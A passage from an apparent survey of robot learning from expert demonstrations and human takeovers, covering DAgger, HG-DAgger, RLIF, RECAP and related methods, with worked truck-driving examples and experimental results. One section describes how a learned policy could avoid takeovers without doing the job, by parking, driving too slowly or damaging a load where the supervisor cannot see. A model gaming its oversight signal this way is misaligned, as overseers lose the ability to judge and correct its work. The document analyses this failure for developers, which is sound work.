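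Other rewards also fit the driver's choice. Doubling both costs leaves the same option best, and if both are zero, all three options tie for best, so a driver who cared about nothing could have made the same choice. Recording the driver in more varied situations narrows the range of rewards that fit. Developers can also apply the formula for comparisons to the recorded choices and look for the weights that make those choices most probable.

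Developers can get a good policy without determining the weights. If a policy brakes as much and loses as much time as the expert on average, it earns the same average reward whatever the weights are, because the policy's totals and the expert's are multiplied by the same weights. Abbeel and Ng based a method on this in 2004. It works only if the features include everything the expert cares about. If a driver eases off because the load feels unstable and no feature measures that, no choice of weights can account for it. Developers are most likely to leave out the features behind tacit judgments, since the expert may never have mentioned them.

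### The manoeuvre the pilot meant to fly

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues at Stanford had a pilot fly a radio-controlled helicopter to help them find a reward and a model of how the machine responds (*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, 2006). They still had to specify the path of each manoeuvre by hand. This was feasible for flips and rolls but failed repeatedly for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter hangs tail-down and swings like an upside-down pendulum.

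Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, got the path from the pilot instead. Their one expert could not fly a perfect tic-toc either, but got it wrong in a different way each time. They treated each flight as a distorted record of the manoeuvre that the pilot meant to fly:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + random error

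The algorithm has to match moments across the recordings because the pilot flew parts of the manoeuvre faster on some attempts than on others. A plain average at each second would mix the top of one loop with the descent from another, and might give a path that no helicopter could fly. The algorithm starts with a guess at the intended path and stretches or squeezes each recording in time to fit it. It then uses the aligned recordings to improve the guess, keeping it roughly consistent with the helicopter's physics, and repeats both steps.

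The researchers relied on the recordings for the parts of the skill that were harder to put into words. They added some advice like that an instructor gives a novice, such as that a good flip stays in one place and a good loop lies in a vertical plane.

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the full method. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers used the best five or so. They inferred the intended path from these flights, but wrote the reward themselves, penalising the helicopter for leaving that path. A fairly wide range of rewards worked, probably because the path was already close to one that the helicopter could fly.

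The helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt. During in-place rolls it strayed about half as far as the earlier controller, with a standard deviation of 2.3 metres against 4.6. In its first complete airshow, a rapid series of different manoeuvres, its typical distance from the intended path was 3.29 metres. That fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers used data from its own flights to improve the model of how it responds. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

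The researchers also had the helicopter land with its engine off, using the air rushing through the rotor to keep it spinning. It made 25 such landings without damage. For the last part of the descent, the researchers took the pilot's best landing and slowed it down so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed. They designed this part of the descent partly from their own knowledge of what a good landing required.

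This is strong evidence that a machine can learn a physical skill from a few imperfect demonstrations by one real expert, and then outperform them. But the method assumes that the expert's errors vary between attempts. If the pilot had leaned the same way in every loop, the algorithm would have treated the lean as part of the intended manoeuvre unless the added advice ruled it out. Aerobatic manoeuvres also have an agreed shape, whereas the best path through traffic depends on what everyone else does.

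### Learning what a good ultrasound image looks like

A *sonographer*, who takes ultrasound images, moves a probe over the patient's skin until the right view appears. Much of that movement is searching, so a robot that copied the path would repeat the wrong turns and follow a route suited to one patient's body.

In *Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking*, Burke and colleagues (2023) assumed that images from later in a search tend to be better than earlier ones. Any two images from the same scan then form a pair in which the later one is probably better. A program can learn a reward from thousands of these pairs much as it would from experts' stated preferences, without the sonographer having to rate anything. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a sonographer passes the best view and has to go back, but a few wrong pairs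 do little harm.

In *Intelligent robotic sonographer*, Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2024) also learned a reward by ranking pairs of images from a few expert demonstrations. They trained the network to separate the features that make a view good from those that only differ between patients. Their robot then moved the probe towards images with a higher predicted reward. It found its targets in artificial blood vessels, a chicken heart and a lamb kidney. The researchers also tested the reward on images of human neck arteries, but the robot did not scan people in these experiments. A living patient breathes, moves and may be in pain, and a sonographer responds to all of this in ways that the images do not show.

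For a nurse or a surgeon, this approach is attractive because it learns what the expert was looking for and lets the robot work out how to get there. It suits tasks that end in a recognisable good state, such as a clear image. It would be much less suited to a long drive, because the last minute of a drive is no better than the first.

### Whether people want a machine to do what they do

All of these methods treat what experts do as evidence of what they want done. Basu and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* They recorded people in a driving simulator, then had them experience several styles of automated driving, including their own. People tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, but they thought the style they chose was theirs. A system that copied them faithfully would have driven more aggressively than they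 wanted.

Later evidence is mixed. *Driving comfort, enjoyment and acceptance of automated driving* (Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems, 2018) compared 20 younger and 20 older drivers in a simulator. The younger drivers were more comfortable with automated driving that resembled their own, which supports copying. The older drivers preferred a faster style than their own. They may have driven slowly because their reactions had slowed, and may not have wanted automated driving to be limited in the same way.

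The participants in both studies were ordinary drivers judging as passengers. People who drive for a living may know their own style better, or may no longer notice it. They also work to delivery schedules, so their logs partly reflect the employer's time pressure. A developer can easily check for this by replaying recorded merges to the drivers who made them, without saying whose they are, and asking which ones they would want an automated truck to repeat.

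## Takeovers as labels: the theory and the tests with simulated experts

In a takeover, the machine makes a mistake and the expert deals with it, so takeovers provide the examples of recovery that recordings of skilled work mostly lack. They also record the expert's judgment that the machine should not carry on. Researchers have turned takeovers into training labels in several ways, which one short run can illustrate.

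An automated truck drives for 20 steps of half a second each. At step 7 it begins to drift towards the edge of its lane. The driver takes over at step 13, steers back to the middle, and returns control after step 16. The truck then drives the last four steps without trouble.

### Copying the correction

The most obvious lesson of a takeover is that the driver's correction was right. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, a method that requires more from the expert than corrections. The expert first does the task, and a policy learns to copy the recordings. Then the policy does the task, and the expert says what they would have done in every situation it reached. Training on these answers and all the earlier data produces a new policy, and the cycle repeats. In the truck's run, the expert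 would label all 20 steps, including the early part of the drift, where a slight turn of the wheel would have been enough.

The policy therefore learns from situations that it got itself into. Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds and data, its extra cost compared with the expert is at most about

u × T × ε

Here T is the number of steps, and ε is how often the policy disagrees with the expert in situations reached during training runs. u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small, and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the result rests on assumptions and does not guarantee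 performance from limited data.

People find it awkward to provide labels for DAgger. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that the expert may be turning a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. Another version of DAgger chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether the expert or the policy controls the car at each step. The controls then seem to lag, and drivers change how they steer, which makes their labels worse.

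In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the driver takes over when they see fit and keeps full control until they hand it back. Only the steps under human control become labels. The truck's run would provide four labels, from steps 13 to 16, and training would ignore the other 16 steps.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Over five layouts, the HG-DAgger policy never hit anything or left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy that only copied demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that this was too little driving to be conclusive. They also warn that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

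The researchers also used the takeovers to decide when to distrust the policy. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the researchers logged how much the networks disagreed whenever the driver stepped in. They used these figures to set a disagreement threshold. In simulation, the policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it.

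### Labelling the steps around the takeover

A policy trained only on corrections can become very good at recovering from a drift without learning to avoid drifting. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues tried to fix this in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), which introduced a method called Expert Intervention Learning, and extended the work in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). The method assumes that the steps just before a takeover were bad and that any other steps the expert left alone were good enough. The policy still learns to copy the expert's corrections.

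Developers have to choose how many steps before a takeover to label as bad. If they choose three, steps 10 to 12 of the truck's run are bad, steps 1 to 9 and 17 to 20 are good enough, and steps 13 to 16 are corrections. Steps 7 to 9 then count as good enough although the truck was already drifting. Choosing six would cover the whole drift, but in a run where only the last step before the takeover was wrong, it would also label five harmless steps as bad.

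The policy learns a badness score for each action in each situation. Training pushes the scores of good-enough steps below a fixed line and those of bad steps above it. It also pushes the score of the expert's action below the scores of the alternatives in the same situation. The policy then picks the action with the lowest score.

Spencer and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that learned to take a corner under a person's supervision. They counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car planned 15 steps ahead. HG-DAgger needed less human control to stop the car from crashing, 223 steps compared with 311. But its policy weaved from side to side, because it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries. Its steering was about 60% jerkier than that of the new method, which had also learned from the smooth stretches where the supervisor did not intervene.

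In simulation, the researchers could vary how readily the expert stepped in. An expert that stepped in too readily prevented mistakes the policy could have learned from, and the policy had almost nothing to learn from when the expert rarely stepped in. When the simulated expert scored similar situations inconsistently, the policy soon stopped improving.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) dropped the assumption that the correction was good. The method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, relies on the idea that people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied this would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations.

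Under RLIF, the last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. In the truck's run, the −1 goes to step 12. Reinforcement learning carries the penalty back to earlier steps through the *return*, which adds up the rewards from a given step onwards and shrinks each one by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9:

return from step 7 = 0.9⁵ × (−1) = −0.59

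The return is −1 from step 12, −0.9 from step 11 and −0.31 from step 1. It is 0 from step 13 onwards, because nobody takes over again. This one run cannot show that the trouble began at step 7. But in other runs the truck will pass the same point without drifting, finish without a takeover, and have a return of 0. After enough runs, keeping straight when passing that point looks better than drifting. The driver's actions at steps 13 to 16 stay in the data as evidence of what happens next, but the policy does not have to copy them.

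The method works only if experts step in at informative moments. For their simulated experts, Luo and colleagues used this model:

P(takeover) = β if Q(expert's action) > Q(policy's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q is the expected long-run reward after an action, and δ is how much worse the policy's action must be before the expert objects. In the tests, β is 0.95, so the expert steps in 95% of the time when the policy's action is clearly worse and 5% of the time when it isn't. The Q values can come from a better policy than the one the expert uses to act, which allows for an expert who judges well but performs badly, such as a coach who can no longer play.

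Luo and colleagues then derived limits on how far the finished policy can fall short of the best possible one:

DAgger: shortfall ≤ (V\* − V_expert) + δε / (1 − γ)

RLIF: shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_expert) + δε / (1 − γ)

V\* is the average return of the best possible policy, V_expert is that of the expert's own actions, and V_judge is that of the policy behind the expert's judgments. The discount factor is γ, and ε is how often the learned policy departs from the expert's actions and from the policy behind the judgments. If V\* is 100, V_expert is 40 and V_judge is 90, DAgger could fall short of the best policy by 60 and RLIF by 10, plus the last term in each case.

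The paper concludes that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But its formulas compare only worst cases, so RLIF could still do worse on a particular task. The proof also assumes that the expert applies one consistent standard at every step.

### RLIF's results

The main tests used simulated experts of varying skill. In one task, a simulated hand with 24 joints had to turn a pen to a target position. In the other two, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper had to move forward. The pen scores below are success rates. For the walker and hopper, 100 is the score of a reference expert, so a policy can score above 100.

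| Task and skill of the simulated expert | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, about 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker, about 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper, about 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF did far better than the copying methods when the expert was poor. On the pen task, its score fell from 64 to 28 when takeovers were random, which suggests that the policy learned from their timing. On the hopper, RLIF still scored 75 with random takeovers, so some of its skill came from elsewhere, probably the 50 expert runs it started with.

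Copying the starting demonstrations alone scored 54 on the pen, so HG-DAgger and DAgger did worse with corrections from the 10% expert than with none. RLIF's 64 is a modest improvement, given that both scores varied by well over ten points. Copying became competitive again when a strong expert was in control most of the time. HG-DAgger scored 113 on the walker when a near-optimal expert took over at random for 85% of the steps.

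The most revealing test varied how well the simulated expert judged when to step in. The walker's 20% expert acted badly, but the researchers had given it near-perfect judgment, and RLIF still learned from it, scoring 103. The score fell to 67 when the quality of that judgment was about 60%, and to 34 when it was 10%. *MILE* (2025) notes that most reinforcement learning methods that use takeovers assume access to the task's reward or to Q values. RLIF's policy never saw the task's reward, but its simulated experts used Q values to decide when to step in.

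Luo and colleagues therefore also tried RLIF with a human operator, who used a 3D mouse to take over a real robot arm. The first task was to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and the second was to hook a piece of cloth and unfold it. Training for each task began with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes, the robot succeeded in all 20 test trials with the peg. It succeeded in 95% of trials with the cloth after seven rounds.

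These results show that a person's takeovers can train a robot without a hand-written reward. But the person was a teleoperator, and it takes little tacit judgment to tell whether either task has succeeded, for example whether a peg is in its hole.

### Preferring the correction to the plan

A supervisor who takes over also rejects whatever the machine was about to do. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) built on this in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. Their system predicts where its proposed action would lead over the next second and shows the path to the supervisor as a row of dots. The supervisor takes over if the path leads to trouble.

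Suppose at step 13 the truck's policy would keep the wheel straight, but the driver steers left. The training method labels steering left as better than going straight at step 13. It applies the same label to the positions the truck would have reached at steps 14 to 17 if nobody had stepped in. The policy learns from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, with the log of its own probability for each action in place of the reward. It also learns to copy the driver's actions.

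Predicting more steps teaches the policy more about the danger ahead but makes the labels less reliable. A driver with two wheels already on the verge at step 13, for example, might not make a small turn to the left. Four predicted steps worked best in the driving tests.

The methods would label the truck's run as follows, with a three-step window for Expert Intervention Learning:

| Method | Steps 1–9 | Steps 10–12 | Steps 13–16 | Steps 17–20 |
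|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Expert's action | Expert's action | Expert's action | Expert's action |
| HG-DAgger | Unused | Unused | Copy | Unused |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Good enough | Bad | Copy | Good enough |
| RLIF | 0 | 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Unused | Unused | Copy, and prefer the correction at step 13 and four predicted positions | Unused |

Cai and colleagues compared several methods in a driving simulator with human supervision. After 10,000 training steps, the new method's policy reached its destination in 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for the next best method and 1% for Expert Intervention Learning. A policy that copied 20,000 steps of human driving did not reach its destination in any test run.

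The displayed path may have helped the supervisor, so a test with a simulated expert helps isolate the effect of the labels. Copying and preferences together reached 81%, copying alone 42% and preferences alone 4%. Preferences therefore add a good deal to copying but can't replace it. The researchers tested the method only in simulation, and it assumes that the expert always knows the best correction.

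### What people do when they supervise

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked the usual assumptions about experts against real behaviour. Eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. When they took over, the robot's latest action was about as good as its actions at other times, but its progress had usually stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. People were reacting to a stretch of behaviour, whereas in RLIF's model they react to a single action.

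The researchers tested how well each model predicted takeovers in data it had not seen. When a model like RLIF's predicted a takeover, it was right 11% of the time, compared with 8% for random guesses. A model based on recent progress was right 17.5% of the time, and it predicted 61% of the takeovers that occurred, compared with 45% for the model like RLIF's. Even the better model was wrong about most of the takeovers it predicted, which leaves much of what makes a person step in unexplained.

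The corrections were poor, as Luo and colleagues had suspected. The researchers estimated that an action during a takeover left the robot, on average, about three times as many steps from its goal as the best action would have, compared with about twice as many for an action in a demonstration. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal.

Four people then supervised six learning methods on two of the simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn within the steps allowed. It had learned quickly with one operator on the peg and cloth tasks, so its success may depend heavily on the task and the supervisor's habits. The ranking of the methods also changed with the kind of simulated expert. For example, HG-DAgger did well when the expert reacted to single bad actions. The ranking matched the one from human supervisors only when the simulated expert reacted to stalled progress. A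 developer who picks a method based on tests with simulated experts could easily pick the wrong one.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method turns RLIF's penalty into a bonus. Steps 13 to 16 of the truck's run would earn a small extra reward, which encourages the policy to explore what the driver did. If the bonus were simply added to the reward, discounting would carry it back to steps 7 to 12 and make drifting look worthwhile. The method therefore estimates the value of future steps separately, without the bonus. It did best of the six methods with human supervisors.

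### Late and needless takeovers

If the truck's driver had waited until step 15, the correction would have shown how to get off the verge rather than how to stay in the lane. With a three-step window, steps 7 to 11 would have counted as good enough. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect of such delays by training HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a simulated expert supervising a humanoid robot. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

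The experts in the simulated highway task were people, who sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Expert Intervention Learning did very badly with this data because it counted too much of the driving that led up to a crash as good enough. Its policy drove faster than those of the rival methods, and every test run ended in a crash or off the road.

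To correct for late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues asked the experts afterwards to rate how late each one had been, on a scale from 1 to 4. In training, they compared stretches of driving that led to takeovers with stretches that did not, taking the delay into account. With this method, 34% of runs ended early, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. When they replaced the experts' ratings with the delay they had asked the experts to leave before taking over, 58% ended early. Truck drivers could rate their takeovers in the same way at the end of a shift.

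A late takeover can also be a sign of skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, responding to plain cues such as a robot stuck near a wall. The experienced operators waited because they knew what the robot could recover from by itself. If developers pool takeovers from both groups and apply one fixed window, they will mislabel some of each. Even when experts step in promptly, their reaction time shifts the boundaries of the labels. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes labelling states as bad until shortly before the driver hands back control, so the first part of a correction shows a good action in a bad state.

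Needless takeovers harm some methods more than others. A driver who takes over to leave the motorway, or out of nervousness, still drives properly, so a method that copies the correction loses little. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) cites an argument that overlong takeovers dilute the useful corrections with driving that the policy could already do. RLIF has a bigger problem, because it penalises step 12 even when nothing was wrong there. The effect of random needless takeovers should largely average out, but if company rules make drivers take over at every toll plaza, the policy will learn that toll plazas are bad and may avoid them.

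### What silence means

When nobody takes over, the record does not show why. The supervisor may approve of what the machine is doing, be looking elsewhere, be unable to see the problem, or have noticed it and decided that taking over was not worth the trouble.

Suppose a truck makes 1,000 merges, of which 100 are bad, and an attentive driver takes over in 90 of the bad ones. If every merge without a takeover is labeled good enough, 10 bad merges enter the training data with that label. If the driver pays attention only half the time, the number rises to 55. Only about 6% of the merges the driver left alone would be bad, so a quick check of the data might not reveal the problem.

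The error is unlikely to be random either. Supervisors tend to pay less attention as a system improves and they come to trust it, and by then the remaining mistakes are probably the rare or subtle ones that developers most need an expert to catch. HG-DAgger avoids the problem by ignoring the steps where the expert doesn't take over, so it learns nothing from them. RLIF gives those steps a reward of 0, the best score available, which trains the policy to treat missed mistakes as acceptable.

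Developers can estimate how much a supervisor misses by planting known errors in a simulator session and counting how many the supervisor reacts to. They can also replay a sample of driving without takeovers and ask the supervisor to judge it. Both methods take expert time, but checking a few hundred merges would show how reliably the lack of a takeover indicates acceptable driving in the rest.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the job

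A truck that pulls onto the hard shoulder and stays there might never provoke a takeover. Under RLIF, it would then have a return of 0, the highest possible. In Luo and colleagues' model, the expert would eventually take over, because it compares actions by their long-run value and would object to standing still. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human supervisors also tend to step in when progress stalls, so in practice a parked truck would probably receive a reward of −1.

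Subtler failures are harder to rule out. A policy could drive a little too slowly to be useful but not slowly enough to annoy anyone. It could also brake in a way that damages the load, and a supervisor watching the road would not see the damage. Developers can add rewards for outcomes they can measure, such as arriving on time with the load intact, but this brings back some of the reward-writing that RLIF was meant to avoid.

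Even an attentive supervisor's takeovers record only whether the driving was bad enough to interrupt. Spencer and colleagues deliberately accept this limit because they want a policy good enough that the expert doesn't need to take over. An experienced truck driver may think one merge clumsy and another excellent without touching the wheel during either. Once the takeovers stop, these methods have no way to tell the two merges apart.

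## Takeovers in trials with real robots and human operators

Every takeover on a physical robot needs a person at the controls, whereas a simulated expert can take over thousands of times without getting tired or breaking anything. Researchers using physical robots therefore also try to learn from the parts of a run when the operator hasn't taken over.

Two earlier designs learn from takeovers in different ways. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) introduced Sirius. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Sirius treats a takeover both as a correction to copy and as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot. It also copies the robot's own actions, but gives little weight to those just before a takeover. HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning. A person corrects the robot while it practises, and the corrections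 are added to both the demonstration data and the data from the robot's recent experience. The policy trains on a mixture of the two and learns to prefer actions that lead to a reward for completing the task. In both designs the person is a teleoperator.

### The RECAP loop

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, a much larger model trained with both corrections and practice. It is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. The paper *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, called RECAP.

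The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of one task. After that, it goes through a loop one or more times:

1. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure. An expert teleoperator watches some of the attempts and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the *value function*, learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps.
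3. Each action gets a positive or negative tag, depending on how much progress followed it. The model then trains on all the actions together with their tags.

The tag depends on the action's *advantage*, which the researchers calculate by looking 50 steps ahead:

advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 3,000 more steps to finish making an espresso. If it predicts 2,900 more steps 50 steps later, the advantage is 3,000 − 2,900 − 50 = 50, because the robot progressed faster than expected. If the robot fumbles during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 3,400, the advantage is 3,000 − 3,400 − 50 = −450.

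Actions that score above a threshold get a positive tag. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own attempts pass. For folding T-shirts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, only about 10% pass. The tag is part of the model's input, so the model can learn from bad actions without treating them as good ones. When the robot works alone, the tag is always positive.

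RECAP skips this calculation for corrections and gives every action the teleoperator takes a positive tag, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well. HG-DAgger relies on the same assumption. However, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that 30% of takeovers left their simulated robot further from its goal, and RECAP would give every action in those takeovers a positive tag.

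### Espresso, laundry and boxes

The robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso, which meant grinding and tamping the coffee, locking the holder into a commercial machine, and serving the drink. In a factory, it had 600 seconds to fold a flat sheet of cardboard into a box, label it and put it in a crate. The hardest laundry task involved 11 types of garment, and the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, with a 500-second limit.

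Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks and cut failures by about half. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

These results are good evidence that corrections and practice together can make a robot reliable enough for useful work. They are much weaker evidence about a barista's judgment. The people who corrected the robot were expert teleoperators, and an espresso counted as a success if the robot finished every step in time without a serious mistake, such as a spill. Taste, which a barista would also care about, was not a criterion.

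### What practice adds to corrections

Amin and colleagues themselves doubt that corrections are enough. A takeover disrupts the robot's work, and even experts' corrections vary in quality. Corrections can fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found, but they do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

When a robot folding T-shirts and shorts approached the speed of the person who had supplied its data, the researchers found it hard to give useful corrections. They therefore gave none, and the robot practiced with only success labels. Its throughput still rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each.

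How much the corrections contributed elsewhere is harder to tell, because no task was trained both with and without them. The espresso data included 429 attempts with corrections and 414 without. For boxes, each round had 360 attempts with corrections and 600 without. Throughput on boxes fell after the first round but ended at twice its starting level. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds. The main text attributes this to practice without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test.

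In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used corrections first and then practice, which makes the effect of each easier to see. Their two-armed robots learned to arrange flowers, fold a T-shirt, charge a phone, assemble a stool and pack a phone in its box. After training on demonstrations alone, the robots had an average success rate of 36.3%. Teleoperators' corrections, used as in HG-DAgger, raised the rate to 81.0%. The robots then practised without further corrections, and the rate reached 97.3%. During this last stage, people only labelled attempts as successes or failures and reset the scene.

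The practice stage used failures to decide which successes to copy. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of the run just before the failure and searched the fleet's successful runs for the ten most similar stretches. The policy then trained more often on those stretches. In a phone-packing test with 16 robots, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers switched off the search and had the policy copy all successes equally, the rate fell to 64.2%, below where it had started, which suggests that successful runs can still contain a good deal that is not worth copying.

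After practice on 96 robots, the policy succeeded in 98.3% of its phone-packing tests. Every test used one of two robots that had supplied no training data, with 120 attempts per task and no human intervention allowed. But this stage needed many practice attempts. The 96 robots made 9,834 in a single day, and with only eight robots, practice made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling stools. The study also doesn't show whether practice could have replaced the corrections, because practice always came after them.

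Yu and colleagues compared their method with their own version of RECAP, which reached 75.0% on phone packing. The comparison probably understates what RECAP can do, because they ran only one round of it, whereas Amin and colleagues used two for some tasks.

Six teleoperators made 20 attempts each at every task, and they packed the phone successfully only 75% of the time. Hardly anyone would fail that often by hand. Much of the difference presumably comes from working through the robot, whose grippers and cameras convey little of what a hand would feel. A nurse or machine operator who corrected a robot through the same controls would be unable to use some of their skill, so their corrections would understate what they know.

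### The steps nobody corrected

Most steps in a supervised run pass without a takeover. HG-DAgger doesn't train on these steps, while Sirius trains the policy to imitate many of them. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) proposes a third option, SeRA, in which later versions of the policy relabel the old runs. A later version has learned from more corrections, so it may produce a better action in a situation that an earlier version handled badly.

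SeRA uses the newest version's action as the new label, but only if there are at least ten later versions to compare and their actions are close together. Those versions could still share a mistake, so the policy doesn't have to match the new label exactly. The allowed error equals the distance between the old action and the new label. If the robot originally moved its gripper 4 centimetres and the new label is 6 centimetres, any movement between 4 and 8 centimetres is acceptable.

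In simulation, with a computer program as the teacher, copying the robot's old actions usually worked worse than ignoring them. In one assembly task, a policy that learned only from corrections and the starting demonstrations succeeded 94% of the time. Adding old actions with weights like those in Sirius reduced this to 62%, while SeRA raised it to 98%. In tests where the policy learned from a fixed set of recordings, removing the check for agreement cut success on the same task from 99% to 10%.

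Li and colleagues also tried SeRA on a real robot that had to pick two tomatoes from a plant and put them in a bowl. A teleoperator corrected the robot with a 3D mouse, and the task didn't require a grower's judgment about which fruit was ready. SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for the policy that ignored the uncorrected steps. A version that kept partly corrected stretches without relabelling succeeded in 12, so the gain from relabelling could easily be chance.

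A truck company with years of supervised driving on file could relabel it at little cost, because relabelling needs no new driver time. But the later policies can only spread the judgment in the earlier corrections. If no driver ever corrected a clumsy merge, every version of the policy may repeat it.

### Staged mistakes and recoveries

Waiting for a robot to make mistakes is slow, and rare mistakes may not happen during training. In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) caused mistakes deliberately. For their tests on real robots, a person disrupted the task, for example by making an object slip, and a teleoperator then corrected the problem. Each of four tasks had 200 ordinary demonstrations and 50 of these recoveries.

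A recording of a recovery begins with a mistake, so a policy that imitates the whole recording may learn to make the mistake too. When Liufu and colleagues added the raw recordings to the training data for folding a towel, the success rate in undisturbed trials fell from 40% to zero. They therefore extracted the recovery from each recording and stored it as a separate demonstration that starts from the bad situation.

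A second stage of training uses the full recordings again, with a score for each moment. Successful actions and recoveries score 1, and actions leading into a mistake score 0. In a run that simply fails, the score shrinks as the run goes on:

score = progress × (1 − t/T)³

Here t is the current step, T is the length of the run, and progress measures how closely the run resembles successful ones. If progress is 0.8, the score is about 0.58 a tenth of the way through the run and 0.10 at the halfway point. The policy can therefore learn something from a good approach that ended in a dropped cup. When the robot works alone, the researchers always set the requested score to 1, much as RECAP always supplies a positive tag.

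The paper's main result is that success under disturbance rose from 20% to 75% on two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, with ten trials each. For this result, the researchers collected four times as many recoveries as the original 50 per task. With the original 50, average success over all four tasks rose only from 20% to 30%, and the first stage alone did slightly better, at 37.5%.

The scores mattered as much as the extra recordings. With the larger set of recoveries, the robot folded the disturbed towel in 70% of trials with the scores and 20% without them. Liufu and colleagues also tested a version of RECAP without practice on the robot. With twice the original number of recoveries, it succeeded in 60% of trials under disturbance and their own method in 65%, but there were too few trials to tell the two apart.

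Staged mistakes would suit jobs where real ones are dangerous. A nursing instructor could use a mannequin to simulate a slipping patient and record how experienced nurses recover. But the policy would learn only the kinds of trouble that someone thought to stage, a limitation Liufu and colleagues also note in their own method.

### Spoken corrections in surgery

A person can also correct a robot by speaking, without touching its controls. Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tried this with a surgical robot in *SRT-H* (2025). One policy issues short instructions based on the scene, and a second turns them into movements of the instruments. The first can also issue a correction when the second makes a mistake. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person watching can speak a better one, and the first policy can learn from it.

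In a test on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, the robot performed part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery. It succeeded on all eight without human help. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, so the result is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a living patient.

The university credited its surgeons with the demonstrations and the research team with the spoken corrections, so the corrections may not have come from skilled operators. Speech would make it easier for surgeons to give corrections, because they can say "move the left arm to the right" without learning new controls. But it has the same limits as interviews, because surgeons have to put their corrections into words.

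### Less human control, as much help

Researchers often report how rarely a person had to step in. Lin and colleagues show that this figure can mislead when software also intervenes. Their system, UniIntervene++, learns to make most of the interventions itself. At intervals during training, it chooses whether to leave the policy in control, steer the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a program written for the task. It receives a small penalty for using help, and regularly makes the policy work alone to check whether the policy has improved. A teleoperator can still take over if something becomes unsafe.

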